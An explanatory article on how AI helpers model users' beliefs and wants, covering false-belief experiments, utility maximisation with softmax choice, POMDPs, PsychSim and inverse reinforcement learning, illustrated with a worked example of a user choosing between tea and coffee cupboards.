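# Utility maximisation, reinforcement learning and POMDPs as models of theory of mind in AI helpers

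## Theory of mind and what an AI helper needs it for

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to another agent and to use them to explain and predict that agent's actions. People rely on it constantly, and the everyday human version is also called mindreading. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of seeing a woman search expectantly through her purse and assuming that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there.

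An AI helper, a system that assists a user with some task, is in much the same position as that onlooker. Users seldom spell out everything they want, and they cannot mention what they have failed to notice. Much of the work on giving helpers a theory of mind uses three mathematical frameworks. Utility maximisation describes how an agent with given wants chooses among its options. Reinforcement learning describes how an agent acts, and learns to act, over a sequence of steps. Partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, describe how an agent plans when it is unsure about the state of the world. All three describe how an agent chooses its own actions, and a helper uses them in reverse to infer what a person wants and believes from what the person does.

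### The false-belief test

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper on chimpanzees. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them yields predictions. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a human actor struggling with a problem, such as reaching for bananas that hung overhead, and then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. On the first four problems she chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah attributed both a purpose and some knowledge to the actor. They also considered a weaker reading, on which she put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. On that reading, her theory of mind would be "restricted to purpose", and she would infer nothing about what the actor knew.

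Telling these apart takes some care, because it is often possible to predict what a person will do without understanding their beliefs. Bloom and German (2000) recount this objection, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others had raised. An observer who knows there is chocolate in the basket may expect someone looking for food to try the basket simply because the chocolate is there. The prediction is correct even though the observer never considered the other person's beliefs, so a good test needs a person whose belief is false.

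The psychologists Wimmer and Perner devised a false-belief test in 1983. Children aged three to nine watched a character put an object in one place and leave. The object was moved while he was away, and the children had to show where he would look for it when he returned. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the first place in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine, according to the abstract reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry. The best-known version uses two dolls. Sally puts her ball in a basket and goes out, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. The child should say that Sally will look in the basket. A child who answers "the box" has given the ball's real location without accounting for what Sally believes. Most children answer correctly from about the age of four, but psychologists still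 dispute whether infants pass versions that need no words.

A less famous part of the 1983 experiment matters just as much for helpers. In a continuation of the story, the character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. Of the children who had understood his false belief, 85% also worked out that he would send the friend to the object's original location and the rival to its new one. Because he was wrong about where the object was, his lie would send the rival straight to it. To predict this, a child has to combine the character's belief with his intention.

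Sally's belief about the ball is a first-order belief, which is a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, use a story that involves both. Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer and goes out, and his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her do it through the window, but she does not see him. He now has a correct first-order belief that the chocolate is in the toy box, while Ayla has a false second-order belief that he thinks it is in the drawer. Children start to pass questions about second-order beliefs like Ayla's one to three years after they start to pass questions about first-order beliefs.

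In the version that Arslan and colleagues gave to 72 five- and six-year-olds, the mother later moves the chocolate again, to the TV stand, while both children are away. Each way of reasoning then gives a different answer to the question of where Ayla thinks Murat will look. Only 17% of the answers were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% named the toy box, where Murat himself believes the chocolate is, and 29% named its real location. Most of the children who failed had considered what Murat believes, but not what Ayla thinks he believes.

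Second-order beliefs become relevant to a helper once its user starts to form expectations of it. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) sorts systems into four groups by what they assume about the user. The simplest assume fixed behaviour. The second group learn a profile of the user's tastes, as recommendation systems do. The third assume a user who plans but treats the system as unchanging. The most advanced assume a user who expects the system to adapt, so the system's model of the user contains the user's model of the system. Çelikok and colleagues placed most existing work in the first two groups.

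### Theory-theory and simulation theory

Philosophers have two main accounts of how people understand other minds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, last revised November 2026) contrasts. According to theory-theory, people reason about minds from a tacit body of laws. One such law is the practical syllogism, which says that someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will decide on that action, other things being equal.

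According to simulation theory, people need no such laws because they can experiment with their own minds. They pretend to hold the other person's wants and beliefs, work out what they would then decide, and attribute that decision to the other person. The encyclopedia borrows a comparison with engineers, who can predict how an aeroplane will behave from aerodynamic theory or by building and testing a model. Simulation theory also predicts a characteristic error, in which people mistakenly attribute their own knowledge to someone else. Many philosophers now favour a mixture of the two accounts.

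Designers of AI helpers face a similar choice. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, likens one form of theory-theory to choosing a class of cognitive models, such as programs built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. He also proposes that a machine with no evidence about a person should begin by simulating that person using its own thinking process. Simulation is riskier for a machine than for a human being. Defenders of simulation theory concede that imagining oneself as a suspension bridge takes a theory of bridges, but reply that imagining oneself as another person need not take a theory of people, because people resemble one another. How far an AI system's planning resembles its user's is an open question in each case.

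### The helper's five jobs

A student walks up and down a department hallway. A passer-by infers that the student is looking for a room and does not know where it is, and stops to offer directions. The encyclopedia entry opens with this scene, and it contains nearly everything a helper has to do with a model of its user:

- infer the goal
- predict the next action
- notice a mistaken or missing belief
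- choose a form of help
- decide whether to speak at all

Robotics researchers have turned such scenes into tests. In an example from *MindPower* (2025), David puts a mug on the kitchen table and leaves, Mia puts it in the dishwasher, and David returns and looks around. The robot has to state that David is searching for the mug, that he thinks it is on the table, and that it is in the dishwasher. It then has to fetch the mug for him. A robot that tracked only David's purpose would know that he wanted the mug but not that he needed help.

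Prediction depends on the same separation. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) describes the user's side as a loop in which the user observes part of the environment, updates a belief, acts on the belief and the goal together, and thereby changes the environment. A language model that has read the whole story tends to answer from the true state of affairs instead of the user's belief, which Qian and colleagues call perspective leakage. Simulation theory predicts the corresponding error in people. When Qian and colleagues made OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fill in the loop step by step before answering, its average score on five theory-of-mind benchmarks rose by 23 points, from about 73%. Those benchmarks consist of written stories with a definite answer to each question, so the gain shows more about tracking beliefs than about helping users.

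Deciding whether to speak is harder, because many false beliefs do people no harm. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) compares its own map of the objects in a home with its estimate of the person's map. It picks out the objects whose positions in the two maps differ by more than a set distance, asks a language model which of them matter for the current activity, such as making a sandwich or doing laundry, and mentions only those.

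*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Its simulated helper watches a household continuously and should do nothing until a false belief or an unmet goal blocks someone. When David is wrong about where the apple is, the robot waits until he has failed to find it, then takes it out of the refrigerator and hands it to him. GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, correctly stayed silent in 99.5% of the episodes that called for no help. That score deserves little credit, because a system that never acts would get 100%. In the episodes that did call for help, GPT-5.4 stepped in at the right time in only 10.6% and completed 3.8% of the tasks. The paper's own system keeps one table of where things are and another of where each person thinks they are. It stepped in on time in roughly 36% of the episodes that required help and completed 14.4% of the tasks,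 but it completed none when the tables were removed.

Waiting until someone is stuck before helping is a debatable rule. It spares the user needless interruptions but lets them walk to the wrong place first.

### How the three formalisms fit together

A helper is rarely certain about any of this, so it needs a way to be unsure in degrees. Probability serves as a measure of how strongly an agent believes something, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Bayes' rule then fixes how evidence should change those degrees. Take each hypothesis, multiply its probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols:

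P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

Suppose one student in five in the hallway is lost, a lost student paces up and down with probability 0.8, and any other student paces with probability 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for "lost" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "not lost". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives two thirds and one third, so a passer-by who sees a student pacing should believe with probability two thirds that the student is lost.

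That result depends largely on the figures 0.8 and 0.1, which are claims about how people behave. A helper has to get such figures from its human model, which is its assumption about how a user with given goals and beliefs will act. Each of the three formalisms is a way of writing down a human model.

Under utility maximisation, an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the agent gives that outcome. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) treats this as one possible theory of how people make sense of one another. For example, a man wants a burger and believes there is a burger joint down the street, so he walks down the street. This is the practical syllogism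 with numbers added, which allow an observer to account for a man who is only fairly sure that the place is open.

Reinforcement learning extends the rule to sequences of actions and to learning. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step and tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected sum. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) defines the reverse problem,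 inverse reinforcement learning, as finding the reward function that makes an observed agent's behaviour most likely.

In an ordinary Markov decision process the agent can see which state it is in, whereas a POMDP models an agent who, like Sally, cannot. The agent receives only partial observations, keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, and acts on those probabilities. *MMToM-QA* (2024) models a person at home this way, with separate beliefs about the location of each object, and infers the person's goal and beliefs together from their actions. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes the approach as expected utility maximisation extended to planning in space and time with incomplete information.

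A Markov decision process is a POMDP whose agent can see everything, and choice by expected utility is a Markov decision process with a single step. Because expected utility is calculated from probabilities, even this one-step choice can represent a person with a false belief, if somebody supplies that belief. A POMDP also models where the belief came from and how the next observation will change it.

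### Two uses of reinforcement learning

The term "reinforcement learning" causes some confusion in this field because it can describe either the user or the way engineers build the helper. As a model of the user, it treats the person as an agent who maximises a reward that represents what they care about. The helper tries to infer this reward. Çelikok and colleagues take this approach, citing cognitive science work that models human decision-making as reinforcement learning under limits on rationality.

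Engineers can use reinforcement learning to train the helper by choosing a reward for it, such as a point each time the user finishes a task. Over many trials, the helper adjusts its policy to collect more points. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (2022) includes an assistant trained this way, which helps an actor who may be wrong about where a door is. A separate theory-of-mind model predicts the actor's goal, next action and intention, and the assistant receives these predictions along with its own observations while it learns.

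Either use can occur without the other. A helper can infer its user's reward and then plan its help without any trial-and-error training. A helper trained on thousands of kitchens may have learned only to fetch the most popular drink, and it could score well without representing anything about what its user wants or believes.

### Ana's cupboards

One task in *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020) shows how closely a person's wants and beliefs are connected. A person reaches for a box after two boxes have been switched. If he didn't see the switch, the system should conclude that he is reaching for the wrong box and that a bystander should hand him the other one. If he did see it, the system should conclude from the same reach that he is going to throw the box away.

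A smaller case of this kind is enough to compare the formalisms. Ana wants either tea or coffee, and before she does anything the two are equally likely. The drink she wants is worth 2 to her and the other 0. The coffee was in the left cupboard and the tea in the right, but her helper swapped them while she was out of the kitchen. She comes back and walks towards the left cupboard.

The helper knows what is in each cupboard. It has to work out from those few steps which drink Ana wants and where she thinks it is, and decide before she reaches the cupboard door whether to say anything.

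## Utility maximisation: inferring wants from choices

Suppose for now that Ana knows about the swap, so she is sure that the tea is on the left and the coffee is on the right. To learn anything from her steps, the helper needs a rule for how a person with a given want chooses between the two cupboards, and a way to work backwards from the choice to the want.

### From wants to choices

Expected utility provides most of the rule. If U(o) is the utility of an outcome o, the expected utility of an action a is:

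EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

If Ana wants tea, the left cupboard has an expected utility of 2 and the right one has 0. A strict maximiser would go left every time, but people get distracted, misjudge things and have reasons that an onlooker cannot see. A helper that assumed strict maximisation would also be unable to correct its mistakes. If Ana wanted coffee but went left for a spoon, the helper would give "Ana wants coffee" a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence could raise it.

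Most models therefore use softmax choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, so a choice gives no evidence about what the person wants. As β grows towards infinity, the agent becomes a perfect maximiser. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes the same two extremes for its version of the parameter. If Ana wants tea, she goes left with probability 0.5 at β = 0, 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 2.

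Because β multiplies the utilities, only the product of the two affects behaviour. A careless person who likes tea a lot can make exactly the same choices as a careful person who likes it half as much. The helper's designer has to fix one of the two scales before estimating the other.

The randomness in softmax choice can come from what the observer doesn't know rather than from the person. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) explains an older derivation from economics. Suppose people always take the option they value most, but part of that value comes from features the observer cannot see. If those hidden values follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a skewed bell curve, the observed choices follow the softmax rule exactly. Economists have used such models for decades to predict which cars, telephone services and refrigerators people choose. On this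 reading, a low β means that the observer is missing a lot of what matters to the person.

### From choices back to wants

The hallway example simply assumed how likely lost students and others were to pace. A softmax model generates such probabilities from wants, and Bayes' rule then inverts them:

P(want | choice) ∝ P(choice | want) × P(want)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; the helper rescales the probabilities at the end so that they sum to 1. With β = 1 and equal distances, Ana goes left with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 if she wants the tea, and with probability 0.12 if she wants the coffee. The two wants were equally likely beforehand, so after seeing her go left, the helper should believe with probability 0.88 that she wants the tea.

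If the helper knows that Ana drinks coffee on four days out of five, it starts from 0.2 for tea and 0.8 for coffee, and the same steps to the left raise the probability of tea to only 0.65.

### The naive utility calculus

People seem to reason about one another in much the same way. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, propose that from early infancy human beings assume that others choose whatever brings the most reward after subtracting its cost:

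utility = reward − cost

Their formal version applies softmax choice to whole plans, with a noise parameter equal to 1/β, and uses Bayes' rule to infer rewards and costs from behaviour. Because the model subtracts costs from rewards, some choices are more informative than others. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine. The colleague probably cares a great deal about good coffee, whereas someone who uses the machine might prefer either coffee.

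The same thing happens in the kitchen if the right-hand cupboard takes Ana 1 unit more effort to reach. If she wants the coffee, the right cupboard is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to her and the left one 0, so she goes right with probability 0.73. If she wants the tea, the right cupboard is worth −1 and the left one 2, so she goes right with probability 0.05. If the helper sees her go right, rescaling these gives a probability of 0.94 that she wants the coffee. She goes left with probability 0.95 if she wants the tea and 0.27 if she wants the coffee, so seeing her go left gives a probability of only 0.78 that she wants the tea, because saving herself a walk would also explain the choice.

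A refusal, by contrast, is stronger evidence when accepting would take little effort. Ana may like coffee quite a lot and still not cross the kitchen for one, but if she won't take one that is already next to her hand, she probably doesn't want it.

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, tested whether children make this kind of inference. Thirty-two five- and six-year-olds, half of them in a control group, met a puppet called Ernie, who easily climbed a 30 cm box but was left out of breath by a 62 cm one. When two treats, a banana and a watermelon, were both on the short box, Ernie chose the banana. When the experimenters moved the banana to the tall box, he chose the watermelon. They varied the order and the preferred treat. Under the calculus, the first choice shows that the banana is the more rewarding treat, and the second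 shows only that the extra effort of climbing the tall box outweighs the difference in reward. A child who only counted choices would instead conclude that Ernie liked the two equally.

Twelve of the 16 children in the test group named the treat that Ernie had chosen when the costs were equal. In the control group, the treats stood on the table beside the boxes, so neither was harder to reach, and 7 of 16 children gave the corresponding answer. The sample was small, and 16 children who were guessing would get 12 or more right about 4% of the time. A second experiment, in which children judged the puppets' abilities instead of their preferences, also supports the effect. Cookie Monster preferred cookies, while Grover liked cookies and crackers equally. Both took the cracker from the short box when the cookie was on the tall one. When asked which puppet could not climb, 12 of 16 children chose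 Cookie Monster, who had more reason to try because he preferred cookies.

*Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* describes earlier work in which ten-month-olds inferred how much a character valued a goal from how steep a hill it was willing to climb for it.

The calculus describes how people interpret others, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that it is not a scientific theory of how people act. They point out that utility theory fails to predict many economic decisions, but argue that the intuitive version works well enough in daily life, much as intuitive physics does. A helper that uses the calculus to model people will therefore make the same mistakes as ordinary onlookers. For example, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that onlookers mistake a failure to help for unwillingness when the person meant to help but planned badly.

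### A strong want or a confident belief

All the figures so far depend on the assumption that Ana is certain where the drinks are. Suppose instead that she wants tea, which is worth v to her, and gives probability p to its being on the left. Going left has an expected utility of p × v and going right has (1 − p) × v, so the left cupboard is better by (2p − 1) × v. Very different values of v and p give the same result:

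| Value of tea to Ana (v) | Her probability that it is on the left (p) | Advantage of going left | Probability that she goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.88 |

In the first row, Ana mildly wants some tea and knows where it is. In the last, she is desperate for tea and has almost no idea where to look. She would be grateful for directions only in the last row, but she sets off to the left equally often in both, because expected utility multiplies value by probability. An observer can therefore infer at most the product from a single choice.

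The helper cannot even be sure which drink Ana wants, because she would also walk left to get coffee if she had missed the swap. Suppose the helper thinks she is equally likely to know about the swap or to have missed it. Her steps then fit "wants tea, knows about the swap" and "wants coffee, missed it" equally well, so the probability that she wants tea drops from 0.88 back to 0.5.

Evans and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a simulated town, where a walker takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café on a day when the noodle shop is closed. She may be avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, wandering, or looking for noodles without knowing the noodle shop is closed. If she firmly believed it was open, the best explanation of her route is that she also likes noodles. Without that belief, her taste for noodles had no effect on her route, so the route is no evidence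 of it.

If the helper sees how far Ana will walk for a cup of tea in plain view, it can estimate v, and then work out p from her choice of cupboard. It can also learn from her reaction afterwards. In another experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues review, four-year-olds watched two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and then one of the puppets said "yuck". The children could tell that this puppet was the one who had never seen the fruits before.

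Estimating v separately works only if tea is worth the same to Ana whichever cupboard it is in. This is a safe assumption for tea, but not for everything. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) describes a woman whose paralysed husband may recover within the year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must give his recovery a 90% probability. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it is worth three times as much to her then, the same indifference implies a 75% probability.

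Even a complete record of choices of this kind could not separate what the person believes from what she wants. In expected utility, each state of the world contributes its probability times the utility of what happens in it. Halving a state's probability and doubling all the utilities in it leaves the product unchanged, and adjusting the other states to match keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The original and adjusted descriptions of her then predict the same choice in every case.

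Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that utilities do not depend on the state. Tsakas proposes a weaker assumption. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he took. She can therefore bet on which one it was, with one set of bets that pays out only if he recovers and another only if he does not, and both sets will reveal her beliefs without mixing in what she wants. Provided that she thinks the drug makes a difference, we can work out how likely she thinks he is to recover from the two sets of bets and the even odds.

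A household helper can hardly offer Ana bets, but it can simply ask her where she thinks the tea is. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) recommends this approach to economists, who also risk confusing preferences with expectations. They should ask people for their subjective probabilities, it argues, instead of guessing them from choices.

### What a one-step model offers a helper

The one-step model is ambiguous, but it needs little computation and can work with very little data. Two possible wants and two cupboards require only four softmax probabilities. Lucas and colleagues applied their model to an experiment in which a squirrel puppet took five red discs out of a box of toys, and three- and four-year-olds then picked the toy that he liked. Over two rounds, they picked the puppet's toy 0.96 times on average when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when half the toys were of that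 kind, and 1.67 times when only 18% were. The model came close to all three figures with a single adjustable parameter, which hardly affected the fit. It slightly underestimated the first figure, perhaps because the children assumed that the squirrel could have declined to take anything.

A helper can also explain its conclusions in ordinary terms, for example that Ana probably wants coffee because she walked past the nearer cupboard to get to it. A designer who disagrees can see whether the value, cost or belief is wrong.

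The model leaves out anything that takes more than one step. It cannot represent Ana opening the left cupboard, finding the wrong drink and turning round unless somebody works out beforehand what each first move is worth to her. It also does not explain where her beliefs come from. The helper's best evidence about what she believes is that she was out of the kitchen during the swap, but the formula has no place for that fact, so somebody has to turn it into a value of p by hand. Alon and colleagues add that this kind of inference rests on the naive assumption that people do not adjust their behaviour for an observer. A shopper who expects the shop to raise the price of whatever she seems to like has a reason to hide her tastes.

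### PsychSim

PsychSim, developed at the University of Southern California, combines utility maximisation with methods for handling beliefs and sequences of actions. Pynadath and Marsella (2005) presented it as a way to model theory of mind with decision-theoretic agents. According to the PsychSim page of the university's Institute for Creative Technologies, people have used the software to simulate how a city's population responds to a hurricane and to train users in cross-cultural negotiation.

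*Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021) explains how an AI helper would be based on utility maximisation. The helper models itself and each teammate as having beliefs, goals and possible actions. To choose an action, it simulates how the others would respond to each option and takes the one with the highest expected utility for itself. It keeps several candidate models of each person and, when it observes that person acting, gives more weight to the models that made the action likely. POMDPs handle the uncertainty, and the helper predicts what other people will do by assuming that they maximise utility.

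A PsychSim helper's models of others are usually simpler than its model of itself. Designers leave out variables that make little difference to the helper's own utility, and use softmax choice to allow for the resulting errors. A more basic limitation is that PsychSim treats all behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. If a person acted at random, it would still infer whichever goals best fitted their actions.

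Pynadath, Wang and Marsella (2013), in *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, measured how far people's behaviour can differ from such a model's predictions. In four versions of a war game, 240 participants negotiated with PsychSim agents over disputed territory. The agents modelled participants as strict maximisers who knew the odds and costs of battle, but only the agents had that information. Participants' offers fell within the expected range 84% of the time in one version and 21% in another.

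In one version the agents expected participants to attack at every opportunity, but they did so only 43% of the time. The agents estimated that attacking would yield only about two percentage points more territory than holding back, so softmax choice with a moderate β would have predicted a far more even split. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that participants may have valued their troops more than the agents assumed, or may have underestimated what they stood to gain from a battle. The first explanation concerns wants and the second beliefs, and the decisions alone don't show which is right. Many of the agents' mistaken expectations did not hurt their results, though, and some improved them.

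*Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) also describes a PsychSim helper, which assisted 13 teams of three as they rescued disaster victims in a video game. The helper estimated qualities such as coordination and motivation from other programs' measurements, without modelling the rescue task itself. It then chose among seven interventions, such as congratulating a player or pointing out that someone was ignoring requests. Its designers set the links between these variables by hand, with what they call "significant guesswork".

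The wider programme also tested other AI advisers and a human one. Teams advised by the PsychSim helper had the lowest mission scores but the best scores for collective effort. The comparison is a weak test of the helper, because its teams tended to be less skilled at the game from the start and it intervened less often than any other adviser. Even teams with the human adviser did not do significantly better than teams with no adviser.

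In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) argues that the tasks were partly to blame. Teams could do well in them without much social interaction, so an adviser that understood its teammates' minds had little to contribute. He argues that theory of mind takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary, and that a helper should first work out whether a situation requires it.

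## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring rewards from sequences of actions

Unlike the one-step model, reinforcement learning can represent Ana turning round at the wrong cupboard, because it values an action by everything that follows from it. A helper can reverse this calculation to infer Ana's rewards from her whole walk instead of a single choice.

### Markov decision processes and the value function

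Ana's kitchen makes a very small Markov decision process:

- **States:** Ana is at the left cupboard, in the middle or at the right cupboard. The tea is on the left and the coffee on the right.
- **Actions:** she walks one place left or right or, once she is at a cupboard, gives up.
- **Transition probabilities:** every walk takes her where she meant to go, with probability 1.
- **Rewards:** each walk costs her 1. Reaching the drink she wants earns her 2 and ends the trip.
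- **Discount factor:** γ = 0.9.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and not on how she got there. The value of a state under a policy π is the discounted sum of rewards that she can expect if she starts there and follows π:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Nobody has to add up every possible future to find it. The Bellman equation, which Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, set out along with the main algorithms, defines the value of each state in terms of the states that can follow it. For an agent who always acts for the best, it comes to this:

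Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose Ana wants tea. Walking left from the middle gives a reward of −1 for the walk and 2 for the tea, so its Q is 1. Walking right takes her next to the coffee, where giving up is worth 0 and going back is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. She would therefore give up, so walking right has a Q of −1. If the tea were worth 3 to her, going back would be worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and she would turn round.

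### Working backwards from a walk

Besides the observed behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of the environment. Most versions repeat four steps:

1. Propose a reward function, such as "Ana wants tea".
2. Solve the decision process for that reward, and turn the Q values into a policy, usually by softmax choice with Q in place of expected utility.
3. Score the observed path by multiplying together the probabilities that this policy gives to each of its actions.
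4. Raise the probability of rewards that score well, lower it for those that score badly, and propose another.

Suppose Ana knows about the swap and β is 1. Walking towards the drink she wants has a value 2 higher than walking away, as in the one-step model, so when she goes left the helper again assigns probability 0.88 to her wanting tea. In a bigger kitchen, each further step would give the helper more evidence.

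### Three versions of the method

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal. They worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy is the best one, and then needed a way to choose among them. As Ruiz-Serra and Harré spell out, their first algorithm picks the reward that maximises

(total gap between the observed action and the next best) − λ × (total size of the rewards)

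where the first total runs over all the states and λ sets how strongly the algorithm favours small rewards. The result is a single reward function that makes the person's choices look clearly right without crediting them with more wants than necessary. Two of the three algorithms need the person's entire policy, including what they would do in situations that never came up.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a probability for every possible reward. Their method assumes softmax choice, which allows for mistakes by the person, and it can start from a few observed actions. It can also include what the helper already knows. For example, if Ana has no interest in most things in a kitchen, the helper can use a prior that gives most states a reward near zero. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is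 a special case of theirs, in which the behaviour is perfect and fully known, the prior is of this kind, and the helper keeps only the most probable reward. In simulations with up to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's.

They also proved that a helper that has to act on its current beliefs should plan for the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. If the probability that Ana wants tea is 0.88, the average reward is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 for handing her tea and 0.12 × 2 = 0.24 for handing her coffee.

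Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole paths instead of separate actions. They describe each path by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and look for a distribution over paths whose average features match those of the paths the person took. Many distributions match, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path over another beyond what the match requires. The probability of a path is then proportional to exp(reward of the path) if actions have deterministic outcomes, but their formula for random outcomes is only an approximation.

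Unlike the Bayesian version, the maximum-entropy version always makes equally good routes equally likely. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. A driver first chooses between two roads, one of which forks later. The Bayesian version applies a softmax choice at each junction, so it gives the unforked route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy version gives each route a probability of one third.

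Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They learned one set of preferences for all the drivers from a fifth of the trips and used it to predict the routes of the rest. The predicted and actual routes overlapped for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for a version that learned preferences by assuming a softmax choice at each junction, and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing the roads and the destination. Learning preferences added about six points, and only 1.5 of those depended on which version was used.

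A helper would usually have to guess the destination too. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), by the same group, used the taxi data to infer a driver's destination from the first part of the route. Such a system could warn a driver about traffic ahead without asking where they are going.

### What a helper gains and what it pays

Engineers often use inverse reinforcement learning only to copy an expert, which doesn't require the inferred reward to be right. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that its algorithm performs almost as well as the expert, measured by the expert's reward function, even though it may never find that function.

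However, copying Ana would not help her. Her reward is useful to know because it still applies when the kitchen changes. If the tea is moved, a helper that has learned only that Ana goes left in the mornings can no longer use that knowledge, but one that has learned she wants tea can work out where she will go next and fetch the tea from wherever it is.

Planning takes most of the computation, because the helper must solve a separate decision process for each reward function it considers before it can score a single step. This is quick in Ana's kitchen, where there are three states and the helper considers two hypotheses. But a kitchen with ten objects that could each be in any of ten places has ten billion arrangements. If each object's value to Ana could be any whole number from 0 to 4, the helper would have nearly ten million reward functions to test.

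Ramachandran and Amir reduced the planning needed by moving between neighbouring reward functions, whose best policies are usually so similar that a few steps of planning turn one into the other. Ziebart and colleagues considered only reasonably good routes. Neural networks can skip the planning but need a lot of data. According to *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019), the best such system at the time needed 32 million training examples to infer goals as well as a six-month-old infant. A baby would need almost 175,000 labelled examples a day to receive that many in six months.

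### Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning

Jara-Ettinger's main proposal is that human theory of mind itself can be described as inverse reinforcement learning. The parts correspond as follows:

| Theory of mind | Reinforcement learning | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | Reward function | Tea is worth 2 to her |
| Beliefs | World model | The tea is on the left |
| Intentions | Policy | Walk left |

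Beliefs and desires together produce an intention, just as a world model and a reward function together produce a policy. People predict what someone will do by running this model of the mind forwards, and infer what someone thinks by running it backwards. In Jara-Ettinger's example, you are waiting for a friend in a coffee shop and she does not turn up. Perhaps she lost track of time. Then you remember that the shop has a second branch next to her office, and realise that she is probably waiting for you there. You weigh several combinations of beliefs and desires by how well each explains her absence.

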